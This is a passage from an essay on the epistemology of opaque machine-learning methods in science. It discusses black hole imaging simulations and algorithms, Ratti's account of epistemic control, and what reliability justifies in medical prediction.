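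Cosmologists ran into the kind of problem the first condition is meant to prevent. They trained a network to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, and it was accurate to within about 10%. But networks trained on one family of simulations failed on another. The cosmologists discovered this without explaining the networks, though it was hard to tell why the networks failed without knowing what they had learned.

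The fourth condition depends heavily on independence. Suppose each of three imaging methods has a 10% chance of showing a ring where there is none. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three show a false ring is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If all the errors come from a shared assumption, the chance is still one in ten. The collaboration used several methods for both black holes and generally trusts only what the methods agree on. For Sagittarius A\*, the results favoured a ring, but the positions of its bright spots varied with the method, so the astronomers do not trust those positions.

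### The opaque simulations of Sagittarius A\*

Doboszewski and Elder consider some ordinary simulations more worrying than the learned methods. To interpret an image of a black hole physically, astronomers compare it with simulations of the hot, magnetised plasma around black holes. These simulations contain a great deal of known physics, and a clear class of models matches the observations of M87\*.

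For Sagittarius A\*, the collaboration compared the simulations with 11 observational constraints: five from the telescope's data, four from other observations, and two on how the source varies over time. None of the standard models satisfied all 11. When the researchers set aside the two on variability, two models satisfied the remaining nine. Six models with less standard assumptions passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the researchers ran the simulations for longer.

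The collaboration doesn't know why. The models may leave out some physics, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because the people who use them can't tell which features account for their successes and failures. This stretches the word a little, because the astronomers also lack knowledge of the target, and nobody could discover a faulty measurement by understanding the simulation better.

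The problem can spread to learned methods through their training data. PRIMO, an algorithm trained on 30,720 snapshots of plasma simulations, produced an image of M87\* about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a deep network and is less opaque than one. It did well in tests on simulated images, including some whose assumptions differed from those in its training data. But Doboszewski and Elder don't trust the extra detail, because it is finer than the telescopes can resolve and no independent method can check it. PRIMO also relied on a mass estimate based partly on the 2019 image, so its agreement with that image is not fully independent evidence. For Sagittarius A\*, a method trained on these simulations could inherit their errors, and a perfectly faithful explanation of the method would describe those errors without showing that they were errors.

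R2D2, by contrast, is a series of deep networks developed for another radio telescope, and each network is a black box. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could adapt it and use it alongside the existing algorithms, because it does the same job and they could compare the results. This makes R2D2 easier to check than the less opaque method.

Doboszewski and Elder therefore see little need for explainability. If independent checks are available, astronomers can find errors by comparing outputs, and without such checks Doboszewski and Elder would not trust the method anyway. They add that a mistaken image of a black hole is unlikely to harm anyone, whereas a defendant may have a right to know why an algorithm rated them likely to reoffend.

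They hope that if people can establish trust in such a difficult case, they can do so in many easier ones. But black hole imaging is also easier in one way, because astronomers already have several imaging algorithms that don't use machine learning, while medical researchers may have nothing comparable. It can also be hard to judge whether methods are independent without knowing what they rely on. If two networks trained at different hospitals both detected COVID-19 from the patients' posture, their agreement would be weak evidence about the lungs, and an explanation could reveal that both relied on posture.

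### Which aims opacity affects

Humphreys feared that opaque computational methods would push people away from the centre of science. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) thinks this is too pessimistic. Ratti defines scientists' control over a method by two conditions, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the method's behaviour responds to the standards of the field, and tracing means that at least some scientists can follow how the method reaches its results. Both conditions come in degrees.

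Whether opacity reduces this control depends on what scientists want to do. In cancer genomics, the best models have too many components for biologists to translate into a mechanism, so they can't judge the models by the standards for mechanistic explanations. But biologists who only want to sort tumours into molecular types can compare those types with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti concludes that opacity impairs control only for "a narrow set of scientific goals". Scientists also choose the data and decide which mistakes matter most, such as whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm.

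"Narrow" seems the wrong word, since Ratti also says that molecular biologists see mechanistic explanation as the goal of their discipline. The argument does show that opacity need not hinder classification when there are other measurements to compare with. Ratti warns that biologists who use learned models may come to put prediction and classification first, because the models are good at them. Tests of reliability would not reveal this shift, because a field's predictions could keep improving while fewer people worked on mechanisms.

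### What reliability justifies

Computational reliabilism is about believing a model's results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people defeasible reasons to treat outputs as "admissible inputs to action and further deliberation". A doctor can therefore have good reason to believe a prediction and still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

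A claim about what causes the sepsis would need a separate justification, because the algorithm only estimates risk. Durán and Formanek do allow one inference from simulations to causes. They think that if several different simulations produce a behaviour that researchers also observe in the world, the structure the simulations share probably corresponds to the behaviour's real cause. This inference is more plausible when people know what the simulations have in common. People usually don't know this about opaque networks, which can also predict well for different reasons, as the transformers with long and short memories did for orbits.

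People can also try to learn about causes by explaining a model and treating what they find as a fact about the target. For a reliabilist, this is a different process from making predictions, and its reliability needs a separate test. Liu and Yang's stroke study comes close to such a test. Most of the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the models did not hold up in later patients. By the reliabilist's standard, nobody would be justified in believing one of these relationships just because it came from a faithful description of a fairly reliable model.
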